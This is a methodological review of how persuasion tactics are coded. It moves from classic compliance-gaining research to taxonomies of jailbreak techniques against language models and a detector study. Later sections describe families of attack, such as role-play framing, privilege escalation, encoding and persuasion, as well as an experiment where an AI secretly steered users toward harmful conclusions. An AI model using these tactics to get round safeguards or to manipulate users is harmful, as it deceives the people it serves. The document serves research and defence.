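The codebook in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of such rules in practice. In the study, 488 people sought advice from an AI system that had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful conclusion, and 238 of them saw warnings about the system's tactics in the chat window. The researchers coded all 1,927 turns that these 238 people typed, using 16 labels in five broad categories. The AI system was trying to influence people who resisted, which is the reverse of a user pressing an AI system to break a rule. The coding problem is much the same, though, and some of the labels describe users' attempts to make the system comply, such as telling it to stop manipulating.

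Most of the rules came from trial and error. One researcher revised a draft using 30 conversations, two others independently applied it to the same 30, and all three discussed their disagreements and clarified the boundaries. They then separately labelled 20 new conversations and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of .82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, before dividing the remaining 188 conversations among themselves.

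Several rules separate similar categories. A user who argues from a specific contradicting case is giving a "counter-example", while one who argues from their own circumstances or values is giving "counter-context". Both labels apply only when the user is clearly opposing the AI system. Asking once whether the system is being manipulative is "manipulation questioning", but accusing it of a pattern of steering is a "bias/agenda callout". Although the coding unit is one turn, a rater applying this last rule needs the earlier turns to know whether the user is describing a pattern. A codebook should therefore state how much of the conversation raters may read, as well as how much text each label covers.

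A turn can carry several labels, but "normal response", meaning a cooperative reply with no pushback, can be combined only with "passive/short response". This exclusion rule prevents a turn from being labeled as both having pushback and having none.

Exclusion rules also affect the results. Smith and colleagues found that 95.7% of turns fell into one of the five broad categories and concluded that most replies were coherent rather than blended. The exclusion rule accounts for part of that figure, because the 747 normal responses could not carry a label from any other category. Among the other 1,180 turns, about 93% fell into a single category. That is still high, so giving each turn only one broad label would have lost little information. But replying to a chatbot's advice takes less effort than persuading someone to make an exception, and people who want a refund may combine more tactics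 in a turn.

A response could be labeled both "passive or short" and "normal", and the published percentages imply that about 160 of the 195 passive or short responses were also labeled normal. With that much overlap, "passive or short" functions as a property, describing the length of a reply whose type is given by the "normal" label.

Some boundaries in the codebook remain unclear. Asking the system to prove its claims is "verification", but asking it to be specific and show proof after a vague answer is a "specificity request". A short refusal such as "just declining" counts as a passive response, and so as non-resistant engagement, although turning down a suggestion looks like resistance. The researchers illustrate the command to stop manipulating with "I need objective advice, not flattery", but their definition requires an imperative and this example is a statement. It would fit equally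 well under their label for rejecting a particular style of argument. Raters learn at least as much from examples as from definitions, so a mismatched example can lead them to misapply a carefully written rule.

The same team had much more trouble labelling the AI system's side of the conversation. The system chose at most one of 17 manipulative tactics for each reply, so single labels should have worked well. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies. They agreed only moderately, with kappa values (another measure corrected for chance) between .352 and .486, so a tactic can evidently be hard to recognise even when it is the only one in a message.

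Smith and colleagues had no priority rule to tell raters which label to use when several fit. They didn't need one because they allowed multiple labels and settled ambiguous cases by discussion. A scheme that allows only one label does need a priority rule, and the ranking will affect every count. Suppose that among 100 messages, 40 claim authority, 50 appeal for sympathy and 30 do both. If authority always takes precedence, the results will show 20 appeals for sympathy instead of 50. Few readers would realize that the 20 excludes appeals that also claim authority.

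### One message coded three ways

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's AI assistant: "I manage a partner firm, your colleague already approved this refund, and I lose my job if it isn't done today." The shop's policy allows this kind of refund only with prior approval.

Under a single-label scheme, the message's label depends on the priority rule. If raters code the first reason given, the label is a claim of status. If they code the reason most relevant to the policy, it is a claim of prior approval. If they code whichever reason seems dominant, many will probably pick the threatened job, but some won't, and nothing in the text can show which choice is correct.

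Marwell and Schmitt's list would make the choice look easier than it is. The plea about the job fits altruism, and neither of the other two reasons has an obvious category, so a rater would label the whole message "altruism". The message would then not appear under "other", and a later check of coverage would count it as covered even though the list has no category for two of its three reasons.

Using multiple labels lets the rater record all three reasons. The rater still has to decide whether "today" is a fourth tactic, time pressure, or just part of the plea. Either choice is defensible, as long as it is written into the codebook in advance. One workable rule is to label time pressure only when the speaker offers the deadline as a reason in its own right. Here the deadline is only the time when the customer would lose the job, so the plea label is enough.

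Property coding adds information about each reason. This table lists questions that a shop might find useful, and another team could choose others.

| Part of the message | Tactic | What the reason rests on | Does it name a harm from refusing? | Could the shop check it? | Would it justify the refund if true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I manage a partner firm" | Claim of status | The customer's position | No | Perhaps, from a list of partners | No |
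| "your colleague already approved this refund" | Claim of prior approval | Someone else's decision | No | Yes, from its records | Yes |
| "I lose my job if it isn't done today" | Plea | The customer's need | Yes, to the customer | Hardly | No |

The last two columns show differences between the claims that the tactic names don't capture. Only the approval would make the refund permissible, and it is also the easiest claim to check. An assistant that looks up the approval can treat honest and dishonest customers correctly without judging how sincere the plea is. But if the assistant grants the refund without checking, the shop can't use any of the three schemes to determine which reason persuaded it. That would require testing versions of the message with different reasons removed.

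Dividing the message into clauses can also hide how its claims are connected. The customer may mention being a manager at a partner firm to make the approval more believable, since such a manager might have dealt with a colleague. Raters who read each clause separately would find the first claim irrelevant. Raters can preserve the connection by keeping the whole message as the unit and marking which words support each label.

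Storing all three labels also lets a team apply a priority rule later, if a benchmark requires one label per message, and change the rule when the purpose changes. If the team had stored only "plea", it would have to reread the message to learn that the customer had mentioned an approval.

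## What factor analyses and checklists measured

A codebook can define the boundaries between tactics, but it can't show which tactics belong to the same strategy. From 1967 on, communication researchers mostly used questionnaires to try to find out. They asked people how likely they would be to use each message on a prepared list, then looked for tactics whose ratings rose and fell together.

### From ratings to factors

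Factor analysis starts from correlations. Suppose a school has its pupils' marks in algebra, geometry, French and Spanish. Pupils who do well in algebra tend to do well in geometry, and those who do well in French tend to do well in Spanish, but maths marks don't predict language marks well. Factor analysis would summarise the four subjects as two factors, which a researcher might name mathematical and linguistic ability. Each subject has a loading on each factor, which is a number showing how closely its marks follow that factor. If the two abilities are related, the researcher can analyse them the same way to obtain a second-order factor, perhaps a general ability. The researcher has to decide how many factors to keep and what to call them, and people with the same data can reasonably disagree about both.

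Marwell and Schmitt applied this method to their 16 tactics. As Boster recounts, they asked 608 undergraduates to rate 64 messages, one per tactic in each of four situations, on a six-point scale from "definitely would use" to "definitely would not use". They then added up each student's four ratings for each tactic and analysed the 16 totals. They reported five factors and two second-order factors that separated positive messages from negative ones.

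In 1977 Gerald Miller, Boster, Michael Roloff and David Seibold repeated the exercise with 168 respondents and 64 new messages based on the same sixteen definitions. They analysed the messages one by one and found eight factors. Messages for the same tactic often fell into different factors. Some factors grouped messages by situation, while others had no obvious pattern. They took this as evidence that the situation strongly affects what people are willing to say.

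The two results are hard to reconcile if factors are natural families of tactics. Some of the difference may arise because one study analysed totals and the other analysed single messages, and 168 people is a small sample for sorting 64 messages. Boster, who had worked on the second study, came to think that the problem was more fundamental.

### Boster's objection

Two tactics correlate in such a survey when people who rate one highly also tend to rate the other highly. If everyone gave the same ratings, there would be no correlations and no factors, however different the tactics were. A factor therefore describes a way persuaders differ from each other, and it may be unrelated to what the messages have in common.

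Items that load on the same factor can differ in kind. In supermarket sales, for example, charcoal and sausages would load on the same factor because customers who buy charcoal often buy sausages as well. That factor identifies people who are about to hold a barbecue.

Boster treats whether one category of message belongs inside another as a question of logic and meaning. To find out whether promises are a form of "rewarding activity", a researcher would check whether every possible promise satisfies the rule that defines rewarding activity. This doesn't require a survey, and no survey result could overturn the answer. Marwell and Schmitt instead surveyed 608 students and used the resulting factors as higher-level categories for their tactics. They also argued that people hardly differ in their use of tactics, and attributed the apparent differences to habits in using rating scales. If they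 were right, the factors would have had no real differences between people to describe.

Boster added that five factors imply at least 32 types of persuader, since a person can be high or low on each, and that eight factors imply 256. He thought this contradicted the many writers who had assumed that everyone will use any tactic in the right situation. This part of the argument is weaker, because personality psychologists routinely describe people by five separate traits without finding the number of combinations absurd. But the main objection doesn't depend on the number of types, since even a perfectly stable set of five factors would classify students rather than tactics.

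### A model with one threshold

Boster's alternative explanation assumes only one difference between people. Persuaders predict how a message will make the listener feel, on a scale from very negative to very positive, and each has a lowest acceptable point on that scale, which Boster called the ethical threshold. Someone with a high threshold will only say pleasant things, while someone with a low threshold will also threaten and shame people.

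If judgement were perfect, a persuader would use every message above the threshold and reject every message below it. Boster added random error for two reasons. The wording of a message can be ambiguous, and the persuader can't be sure how this particular listener will react. If the error follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, the probability of using a message is

P(use) = Φ(A − T)

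where A is the emotional impact that the persuader expects, T is the persuader's threshold, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For someone with a threshold of 0, a message with an impact of 1 has a .84 chance of use, and one with an impact of −1 has a .16 chance. When the impact equals the threshold, the chance is .50.

The model assumes that everyone ranks the messages in the same order from nasty to nice. That assumption seems safe for threats and compliments, but less so for a message like "you owe me", which some people would take as a joke between friends and others as an insult.

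### How one trait can look like several

The formula produces an S-shaped curve, whose flat ends can make a factor analysis misleading. The table applies the model to three imaginary persuaders and two kinds of message.

| Persuader | Threshold (T) | Chance of using a pleasant message (A = 2) | Chance of using an unpleasant message (A = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | .50 | Almost 0 |
| Moderate | 0 | .98 | .02 |
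| Unscrupulous | −2 | Almost 1 | .50 |

The strict persuader differs from the other two in using the pleasant message less often, since they both use it nearly every time. Only the unscrupulous persuader uses the unpleasant message more than rarely. If the three kinds of people are equally common, the chances of using two equally pleasant messages correlate perfectly, as do the chances of using two equally unpleasant ones, but the correlation between a pleasant and an unpleasant message is only about .57. No single factor can reproduce that pattern, so a factor analysis will produce two, even though the three people differ only in their thresholds. Adding messages of intermediate pleasantness can produce further factors.

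Test designers already knew about this problem and call the resulting factors "difficulty factors". In a maths exam, easy questions separate the weakest pupils from everyone else and hard questions separate the strongest, so factor analysis may report one "ability" for easy questions and another for hard ones.

If Boster was right, tactics should group together according to how willing people are to use them, whatever their content. When the tactics are listed in order of average willingness, neighbouring tactics should correlate most strongly, and the correlations should shrink as tactics get further apart in the list. Boster found this pattern in both sets of data, with a few exceptions. When he reduced each set to two factors, the threats in the 1977 study were the only remaining exception.

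His tables show this even more plainly. In Marwell and Schmitt's data, the eight tactics on one factor are exactly the eight that students were most willing to use. They include negative expertise, which warns the target that refusing will bring harm, while altruism, a plea for help, falls into the other group with threats and punishment. Those placements are hard to explain by the content of the messages. In the 1977 data, altruism rose from ninth to third in order of willingness and debt from twelfth to ninth, and both moved into the more acceptable group. The definitions of the two tactics had not changed, but different people had written the messages.

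This is strong evidence against treating the factors as families of tactics, but it doesn't prove that only one trait is at work. The scores for the two groups of tactics correlated at .71 in the first study and .69 in the second. Two separate but related traits, such as a readiness to be charming and a readiness to be harsh, could produce similar correlations. Boster also plotted the use of messages against people's willingness to use messages of any kind. Nobody below average in willingness used the harshest quarter of the messages, and everyone above average made full use of the mildest quarter. The model predicts both curves, but a rating scale with a lowest and a highest point tends to flatten results at its ends anyway.

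If the threshold is a real trait, it should be related to other facts about a person. In a third study, 138 people rated 96 messages and filled in a questionnaire on Machiavellianism, the willingness to manipulate others. Their total willingness to use the messages correlated only .18 with the whole questionnaire, but .35 with the part that measures cynicism about other people. The .35 correlation is modest, and both measures relied on self-reports.

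### Situations or sentences?

Miller and his co-authors wanted to know whether people choose different tactics with intimates than with strangers, and in lasting relationships than in brief encounters. They wrote four situations to cover the combinations, and each of the four co-authors wrote all sixteen messages for one situation. A difference in ratings between two situations could therefore come from the situations, the wording of the particular messages, or the habits of the two writers. Because each situation had only one message per tactic, the ratings of a single tactic could not distinguish these explanations.

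Threats show how much the sentences written for each tactic can matter. Boster's examples range from "I won't fix dinner tonight" to "I want a divorce", and both fit the definition. In the 1977 data, the interaction of intimacy and length of relationship accounted for 48% of the variation in ratings of threats, compared with about 3% for a typical tactic. This gap more likely arose because some co-authors wrote much nastier threats than others, since it would be strange if the situation strongly affected threats and almost no other tactic.

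Boster tried to reduce the confound by adding up each person's ratings across all the tactics, so that the quirks of single messages would partly cancel out. Situation then explained at most 8% of the variation. Without threats, that figure fell to 4%, about what he would expect from random differences in wording alone.

The same method gave a different result when applied to Marwell and Schmitt's data. Students were more willing to press someone when they could see it as for that person's own good, as when a father wants his son to study. This accounted for 13% of the variation, too much for wording to explain easily. But Boster noticed the distinction only after examining the results, and he had just two situations of each kind. He treated the effect as lowering the threshold, which fits the model, though he admitted that the model had not predicted it.

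In 1985, Dillard and Burgoon also found that situations had few effects on the choice of messages, all of them small. They tested seven characteristics of situations in two studies. One used imaginary situations, and the other asked people to recall a real occasion when they had tried to persuade someone, so artificial scenarios can't be the whole reason for the weak results. Perhaps situations matter little, or perhaps they matter a good deal and researchers were using a poor instrument to detect their effects.

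In the 1977 data, a message's tactic accounted for 55% of the differences in average willingness among the 64 messages. Knowing that a message is a moral appeal rather than a compliment therefore helps predict how acceptable people will find it. This comparison of messages gives some support for the sixteen definitions as categories of message, which the factors, derived from comparing people, had not provided.

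### The dispute over checklists

All these studies used the selection procedure, in which people rate messages that researchers have written. In the construction procedure, people write their own. *Item Desirability Effects in Compliance-Gaining Research* (Burleson, Wilson and colleagues, 1988) argued that the selection procedure is much less sensitive than the construction procedure to differences between situations and between people. It attributed this to item desirability, a tendency to give high ratings to messages that sound respectable.

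Burleson and colleagues ran seven studies on two checklists, Marwell and Schmitt's and the inductive one by Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin. How socially appropriate a message seemed closely predicted how likely people said they were to use it. This effect appeared with both lists, so collecting tactics from ordinary people, as Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin did, had not prevented it. It was much weaker in the construction procedure. The checklist ratings were also relatively unreliable, and Burleson and colleagues advised researchers to give up checklists altogether.

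Boster, Seibold and the psychologist John Hunter replied, and Burleson and Wilson wrote a rejoinder. All three who replied had a stake in the method, since Boster and Seibold had co-written the 1977 study and Hunter had helped Boster with the mathematics of the threshold model. The exchange evidently did not end in agreement. Hunter titled his reply "Failure of the Social Desirability Response Set Hypothesis", and Burleson and Wilson titled their rejoinder "On the Continued Undesirability of Item Desirability".

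The finding about appropriateness can't settle the matter, because the threshold model predicts it too. People who really choose messages by how the listener will feel will truthfully say they would use the pleasant ones, and people who only want to look good will give much the same answers. If a father rates "I'll stop your pocket money" as something he would never say, his answer fits both accounts. The only way to tell them apart is to find out what he says when his son won't do his homework. Boster had written in 1977 that researchers would need to check these self-reports by observing behaviour.

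The other findings of Burleson and colleagues are more damaging, because unreliable ratings make every correlation weaker and less stable, which undermines both the factors and any effects of situation. But the construction procedure also has a weakness. Someone who writes one message for an imaginary listener shows only what they would try first, which according to Boster's model will be the most pleasant option available. They may turn to threats only after the listener refuses, so a single message can miss those threats.

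The two procedures sometimes agree. *The Impact of Situational Dimensions on Compliance-Resisting Strategies* (O'Hair, Cody and O'Hair, 1991) used both to study how people resist requests. Under both procedures, the situation had similar effects on negotiating, justifying a refusal and "positive identity management", which people used more in intimate relationships than in others. The study is only indirect evidence against the advice to abandon checklists, because it covered resisting requests rather than making them.

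*Advocating for controversial issues* (2003), a study of whether activism changes the tactics people say they would use, still used the threshold model after the dispute. It placed tactics on one line from prosocial to antisocial, and treated a person's ethical threshold as setting both how many tactics they will consider and how antisocial those tactics may be.

### Three ways to score the same ratings

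Even researchers who accepted checklists disagreed about what to calculate from them. *Compliance-Gaining Message-Selection* compared the three usual choices: a score for each item, a score for each group of items (usually found by factor analysis), and a single total. Boster also used a single total to estimate the threshold.

Whether a study scores tactics separately, in groups, or as a single total can change its conclusion. Suppose that after a training course, people say they would make fewer threats and more promises. Separate scores would show both changes. Group scores would too if threats and promises were in different groups, but might show neither if they were in the same one. A single total could stay the same, in which case the researcher would conclude that the course had no effect.

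Only one of the three kinds of score matched people's behaviour in Dillard's two studies, so researchers had been publishing the other two with no demonstrated connection to what people do. Factor analysis can't reveal this failure, even when it produces a tidy set of factors, because it compares ratings only with other ratings.

### Nine tactics at work

Research on influence in organisations took a similar approach with a different questionnaire. Employees report how often their boss uses each tactic on them, so they don't have to predict their own behaviour. Mullaney combined 16 such studies, with 1,774 employees in total, to find out how nine tactics group together.

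Earlier writers had sorted workplace tactics into "hard", "soft" and sometimes "rational" groups, but disagreed about where rational persuasion and exchange belonged. Mullaney turned their proposals into five competing models and tested these and a one-factor model against the pooled correlations. He preferred a two-factor model. The hard factor contains pressure, coalitions and legitimating (claiming authority for a request). The soft factor contains the other six tactics: rational persuasion, inspirational appeals, consultation, ingratiation, exchange and personal appeals. In his interpretation, hard tactics threaten the employee's freedom to refuse and soft tactics respect it.

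The fit was mediocre. Mullaney wanted an index of error below .08 and got .086, though a single-factor model did worse, at .10. A model with a separate rational factor fitted slightly better, but that factor correlated perfectly with the soft one, so he merged them. Pressure loaded only weakly on the hard factor, at .43 compared with .79 for each of the other two hard tactics. The 16 studies also differed more than he would have liked, so their pooled correlations may not reflect the structure of influence in any particular workplace.

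The hard and soft factors correlated at .72, so employees who reported more threats and appeals to authority also tended to report more flattery and reasoned argument. This suggests that hard and soft tactics weren't just alternatives, because bosses who relied on one would then be expected to use less of the other. Some bosses may try to influence people more than others do, using both kinds of tactics. Some employees may also notice or remember more attempts.

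Other evidence gives reason to doubt the reports. Mullaney cites a study by Gerhard Blickle that compared how people described their attempts to influence someone with how the targets described them. The two sides' reports correlated at only .18 for rational persuasion, .17 for pressure and .04 for appeals to higher authority. An employee who dislikes a boss may well remember a reminder as pressure. In one sample of 70 business students with full-time jobs, the soft factor accounted for 71% of the variation in how they rated their relationship with their boss, a figure so high that the two questionnaires may largely have been measuring the same feeling.

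Boster's objection also applies here, because the factors come from differences between employees' reports about their bosses. They could reflect kinds of boss or working relationship, or habits of reporting, so they can't show that reasoned argument and flattery are the same sort of message, even though both are classed as "soft".

The groups did have some practical value. Soft tactics predicted employees' commitment to a request in the three samples with suitable data, and hard tactics predicted resistance in the one sample that measured it. Single tactics mostly added little to these predictions, but there were exceptions. After Mullaney controlled for the soft factor, rational persuasion (giving good reasons) explained a further 5% of the variation in commitment in a hospital sample and 8% in a sample of Spanish police officers.

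Like the public ratings that Muir and colleagues collected, these studies found a division between more and less acceptable ways of influencing people, even though the respondents, lists and questions differed. People clearly notice that division, but it does little to help a safety team separate a claim of rank from a claim of expertise, or decide whether a plea belongs in the same category as a bribe.

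### User types in AI conversations

A team with thousands of labelled chats could easily repeat Marwell and Schmitt's mistake. Suppose a shop counts the tactics in each conversation with its AI assistant and finds that claims of urgency, claims of prior approval and demands for a manager tend to occur together. This may happen only because persistent customers try several tactics, while others give up after one refusal. Almost any two tactics will then correlate across conversations of different lengths, and a factor based on those correlations would measure the customers' persistence rather than any similarity between the tactics.

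Another group of tactics might appear together because professional resellers have learned the same script. The shop could use that finding to look for resellers, but it would not be a good reason to put the tactics under one strategy, because they would stop appearing together once the resellers changed their script or left. Comparing the groups that appear among different kinds of user, and among conversations of similar length, would reveal some of these misleading groups. Putting tactics under one strategy still requires support from their definitions or evidence that the system responds to them in the same way.

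Benchmark scores carry a similar risk. If researchers test thirty models against ten tactics and factor-analyze the success rates, the factors will describe differences between models. Tactics that work on nearly every model will separate the most resistant models from the rest, while tactics that seldom work will separate the weakest. The analysis could therefore suggest two kinds of vulnerability when the models differ only in general resistance, just as it can suggest two kinds of persuader when people differ only in their thresholds.

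## Taxonomies of tactics used against AI systems

Users began trading jailbreaks on social media in 2022, and by 2023 several research groups were sorting them into types. In *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023) criticized these classifications as often ad hoc and lacking a theoretical basis. Kellermann and Cole had made a similar criticism of lists of human tactics in 1994. Later lists of jailbreaks fixed some of the faults of these earlier lists but repeated others.

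### Levels of language

Rao and colleagues thought that nobody could list every possible technique, so they looked for a few levels at which any technique must work. They borrowed the levels loosely from linguistics:

- Orthographic techniques change the script or encoding of the text.
- Lexical techniques depend on particular words or strings.
- Morpho-syntactic techniques depend on the structure of a sentence.
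- Semantic techniques depend mainly on literal meaning, such as an open instruction to do a different task.
- Pragmatic techniques depend on meaning beyond the literal, as in a promise, a plea or a role-play.

Nearly all of Marwell and Schmitt's tactics would fall under the last heading. A customer who pleads for a refund, one who offers a good review and one who threatens to sue would all get the same label. A user who disguises one task as another would get it too, though this may involve no persuasion. The only subtype that resembles a human tactic is "instruction repetition", in which the user repeats a request as if pleading or insisting. A safety team could not use this scheme to find out whether flattery works on a model.

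Rao and colleagues believed that the five levels cover every attack by someone without access to the model's internals, because they had derived the levels from first principles. They made no such claim for the subtypes. The argument is reasonable, but all text has spelling, words, structure and meaning. Categories this general will cover every attack, but a reader learns little about an attack from them.

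The boundaries between levels are also uncertain. An attack counts as semantic if its meaning plays "the most pivotal role", which leaves a lot to the rater's judgment. When Rao and colleagues classified another group's techniques under their own scheme, they put poems and changes of style at both the orthographic and the pragmatic level. This may have been deliberate, since they allowed a message to have several labels, but they gave no rule for deciding when a poem belongs to one level, the other or both.

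The researchers reported a kappa of .6 between human raters, who judged whether a model had strayed from its task and whether the attacker had got what they wanted. This doesn't measure agreement on the taxonomy. The raters didn't have to recognise the techniques, because the researchers had written the 55 attacks themselves to represent the different types.

### Forty techniques from social science

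Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, drew their taxonomy directly from research on human influence. It has 40 techniques, each with a definition and an example of how to persuade someone to stop smoking. They describe it as having 13 strategies, but their table has 15 headings, 12 under "ethical" and three under "unethical".

An appendix links every technique to the literature, which makes the list unusually easy to check. It cites 20 works from psychology, communication, sociology and marketing, and 18 of the 40 techniques are each linked to only one. It cites none of the compliance-gaining lists from 1967 to 1990, although it does cite a handbook chapter that Dillard co-wrote. Zeng and colleagues therefore got the results of that research only second-hand, and had little reason to encounter the old disputes about overlapping categories.

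Some of the overlaps between tactics reappeared. "Logical appeal", which means using reasoning but "not necessarily with lots of information", overlaps with "evidence-based persuasion". They seem to differ in how much evidence the speaker gives, but the example of a logical appeal lists three health risks and the minutes of life lost per cigarette, so a rater could just as well label it evidence-based persuasion.

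Other labels depend on whether the speaker is honest. Suppose a customer tells a shop's AI assistant that they are a regional manager. If the customer is lying, the claim is misrepresentation, which falls under the deception heading along with false promises and false information. If the claim is true, it has no obvious place, because the names of the three techniques based on credibility (expert endorsement, authority endorsement and non-expert testimonial) suggest that someone else is vouching for the request. The rater would need the shop's staff list to label the message.

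The split between ethical and unethical strategies has a similar problem, because it depends on judging whether the persuasion has negative effects on the target. Time pressure and negative emotional appeals both count as ethical, though either can be unpleasant to receive.

The list also mixes single-message and multi-message tactics. It puts foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face, which a rater can't recognise from a single message, under the same heading as "public commitment", which a user can invoke in one sentence.

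The oddest entry is "reciprocity", which Zeng and colleagues put under "linguistics-based" and define as adapting to the other person's linguistic style. In most research on influence, reciprocity means the obligation to return a favour, which a reader would expect to find under exchange. One of their two sources for the entry is a 1993 article on how people in conversation adapt to each other, which is also the source for the neighbouring entry, "compensation". The other is Cialdini and Goldstein's review of compliance research, which uses the term in its usual sense. The table seems to have merged two ideas that share a name. It still lists returning favours, as "favor", but anyone who looks up the results for reciprocity will probably misread them.

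These faults matter less for the list's intended purpose. Zeng and colleagues gave the definitions and examples to a language model so that it could rewrite requests persuasively. A writer can produce a logical appeal without deciding exactly how it differs from an evidence-based one, but a rater has to distinguish the two to label a message. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that they concentrated on single messages, although persuasion often takes several turns and some of their techniques depend on what came before. Muir and colleagues, by contrast, built their taxonomy for conversation between two people.

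Three experts checked whether the rewritten requests used the techniques they were supposed to. After practising on the same 40 messages and discussing their disagreements, each expert judged a different set of 80. They accepted 223 of the 240, or 93%. This shows that the language model could usually follow the definitions, but not that raters could pick the right technique from a list of 40 techniques, because each expert already knew which one to look for. Each message in the main check had only one rater, so the check could not measure agreement between raters.

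Other researchers have since used the list to label dialogue. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), for example, applied it to thousands of simulated conversations to find out which techniques language models use on people.

### Students against an Italian model

For *Guarding the Guardrails*, Francesco Giarrusso and three co-authors at Sapienza University of Rome based their work on attacks written by 48 master's students. They asked each student to spend two hours trying to get round the safeguards of Minerva, a small Italian language model. The nine tasks included getting the model to make biased statements, make false ones and reveal a hidden word. The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian and about three messages long, and the model complied in 185.

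The researchers combined earlier lists into seven families and revised them based on what the students had done. They then labelled all the conversations by hand, allowing several labels each.

| Family | What the user does | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Gives the model a role, or sets the request in a story or a supposedly harmless context | 696 |
| Goal conflict | Gives the model aims that compete with its safeguards | 624 |
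| Cognitive overload | Distracts the model or makes the request complicated | 289 |
| Persuasion | Uses reasons, feelings, obligations or pressure | 250 |
| Data poisoning | Builds up false or harmful material in the conversation | 198 |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the text | 139 |
| Privilege escalation | Claims or simulates special rights | 100 |

Persuasion appeared in 18% of the conversations. That share may be quite different among ordinary customers, who haven't been studying AI and could lose a refund. Conversations in which the students used some technique have nearly two family labels on average, which supports the decision to allow more than one label per conversation.

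#### From forty techniques to six

Giarrusso and colleagues reduced Zeng and colleagues' 40 techniques to the ones they considered most relevant to jailbreaks, added observations from other work, and arrived at six categories of persuasion:

- Logical and evidential persuasion presents the request as rational or supported by data.
- Authority and norm-based persuasion cites real or invented authorities, such as experts.
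- Emotional, reciprocity-based and commitment-based persuasion suggests that the model owes the user help, by means of feelings, praise or past cooperation.
- Instruction repetition repeats the request until the model complies.
- Urgency and scarcity-based persuasion claims that time or resources are short.
- Manipulative and coercive persuasion uses pressure or threatens bad consequences.

Six categories are easier to apply than 40, and they remove some of the most awkward boundaries, such as the one between logic and evidence. But the emotional category combines pleas for help with reminders of past favours, which Marwell and Schmitt had separated as altruism and debt. If a model often complied with messages in this category, nobody could tell whether the appeals to sympathy or to obligation were working.

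The merging also changed the meaning of "reciprocity". Zeng and colleagues used the term for matching someone's style, while Giarrusso and colleagues use it in its more usual sense of a feeling of debt. Results for "reciprocity" in the two studies therefore refer to different things. Instruction repetition came from Rao and colleagues, who had treated it as a pragmatic technique.

#### Where a claim of authority belongs

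The customer who claims to be a regional manager is hard to classify in this taxonomy too. Persuasion includes invoking "real or fabricated authority" and privilege escalation includes claiming an administrative role, so the claim fits both equally well. The examples suggest a distinction, since the persuasion example cites an outside body and the privilege example declares that the model is in a special mode. But neither resembles a person claiming rank for themselves, and no written rule settles which family applies. The claim might even belong to a third family, because one example of a supposedly harmless context mentions government authorisation.

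Letting raters apply several labels does not solve this, because the claim is still only one tactic. Any comparison between persuasion and privilege escalation will depend partly on how raters label such claims. The same problem arises when a customer works up from a small store credit to a large one, which could be commitment-based persuasion or the gradual form of "data poisoning".

#### Refining and testing on the same conversations

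Giarrusso and colleagues don't report how many people labelled each conversation or how often the labellers agreed. They call the taxonomy "empirically validated", but they refined it on the same conversations they then labelled with it. If a student's message had fitted no category, they could have added one. A good fit was therefore almost guaranteed, and it is weak evidence that the taxonomy would fit messages from new users.

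If the labels are accurate, the counts still fairly describe what these students did. To test coverage, the team would have to freeze the categories and apply them to a held-out sample. Its planned second challenge, with longer conversations, would be a good opportunity. The team would also need an "other" label. Without one, a tactic that nobody had thought of could end up in the nearest family or under "no technique", which covers 110 conversations.

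#### What the taxonomy did for detection

To test whether the taxonomy helps a detector, the researchers took 91 of the successful conversations, excluding tasks where malicious intent was debatable. GPT-5 read the user's messages and judged whether they were a jailbreak attempt. It detected 60 of the 91 (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with it. It detected 13 conversations only with the taxonomy and two only without it. If the taxonomy made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

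It is much less clear that GPT-5 became better at telling attacks from ordinary requests. All 91 conversations were attacks, so a detector that flagged every conversation would have scored 100%. A long description of jailbreak techniques might make a model more likely to flag any conversation, or it might change what the model counts as a jailbreak. The gain was largest for attempts to make the model state falsehoods, which GPT-5 may not have counted as jailbreaks until the taxonomy gave it a category for them. Adding harmless conversations, and comparing the taxonomy with a general warning of the same length, would separate these explanations.

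GPT-5 did poorly when it had to name the techniques likely to make the model comply. With the taxonomy, it found on average 26% of the correct families, compared with 22% without it, and 20% of the categories one level down, compared with 14%. Without a figure for agreement between human labelers, we can't tell whether GPT-5 is bad at this task or the human labels are hard to reproduce.

### Cues that build up over a conversation

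*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) builds a list of 11 signs of manipulation, called cues, into a defence. Before each reply, a model notes any cues and weighs an innocent reading of the conversation against a hostile one. The model then answers fully, answers cautiously or declines. Some of the cues come from Cialdini's principles of influence and a 1966 study of the foot-in-the-door technique, and others come from published attacks.

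| Family | Cues |
|---|---|
| Social engineering | Building rapport; emotional pressure; claiming authority; claiming an academic purpose |
| Structural attacks | Gradual escalation; splitting a task into harmless-looking parts; approaching the target through something related |
| Reframing | Hypothetical or fictional framing; presenting the request as normal |
| Evasion after a refusal | Using the model's earlier replies as leverage; disguising the request |

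Each label applies to the latest message together with everything before it. The rater can therefore see whether a smaller request came first, which deals with the difficulty foot-in-the-door posed for Zeng and colleagues' list. The rater must also say which turns contain the evidence.

The codebook has several rules against overlap. Raters should choose the most specific cue and add another only if it captures something the first does not. The codebook also distinguishes gradual escalation, in which the user moves from broad to specific requests, from task-splitting, in which the user assembles distinct parts into a harmful whole.

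Some rules require raters to judge the user's intentions. Friendliness counts as rapport-building only if it "appears preparatory for later compliance", and a claim of authority counts only if the user is using it as leverage. These rules should prevent many false alarms, such as flagging a nurse who mentions her job in passing. But if a study found that these labels predict bad intent, the finding would be partly circular, because raters had already looked for bad intent when they assigned them.

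The taxonomy groups claims of rank and claims of expertise under one cue, and it has no clear place for threats or bribes. A customer who threatens to sue the shop isn't showing distress or appealing to guilt, so "emotional pressure" doesn't really fit. This gap may exist because all 4,000 hostile conversations came from automated attack programs, which don't get angry.

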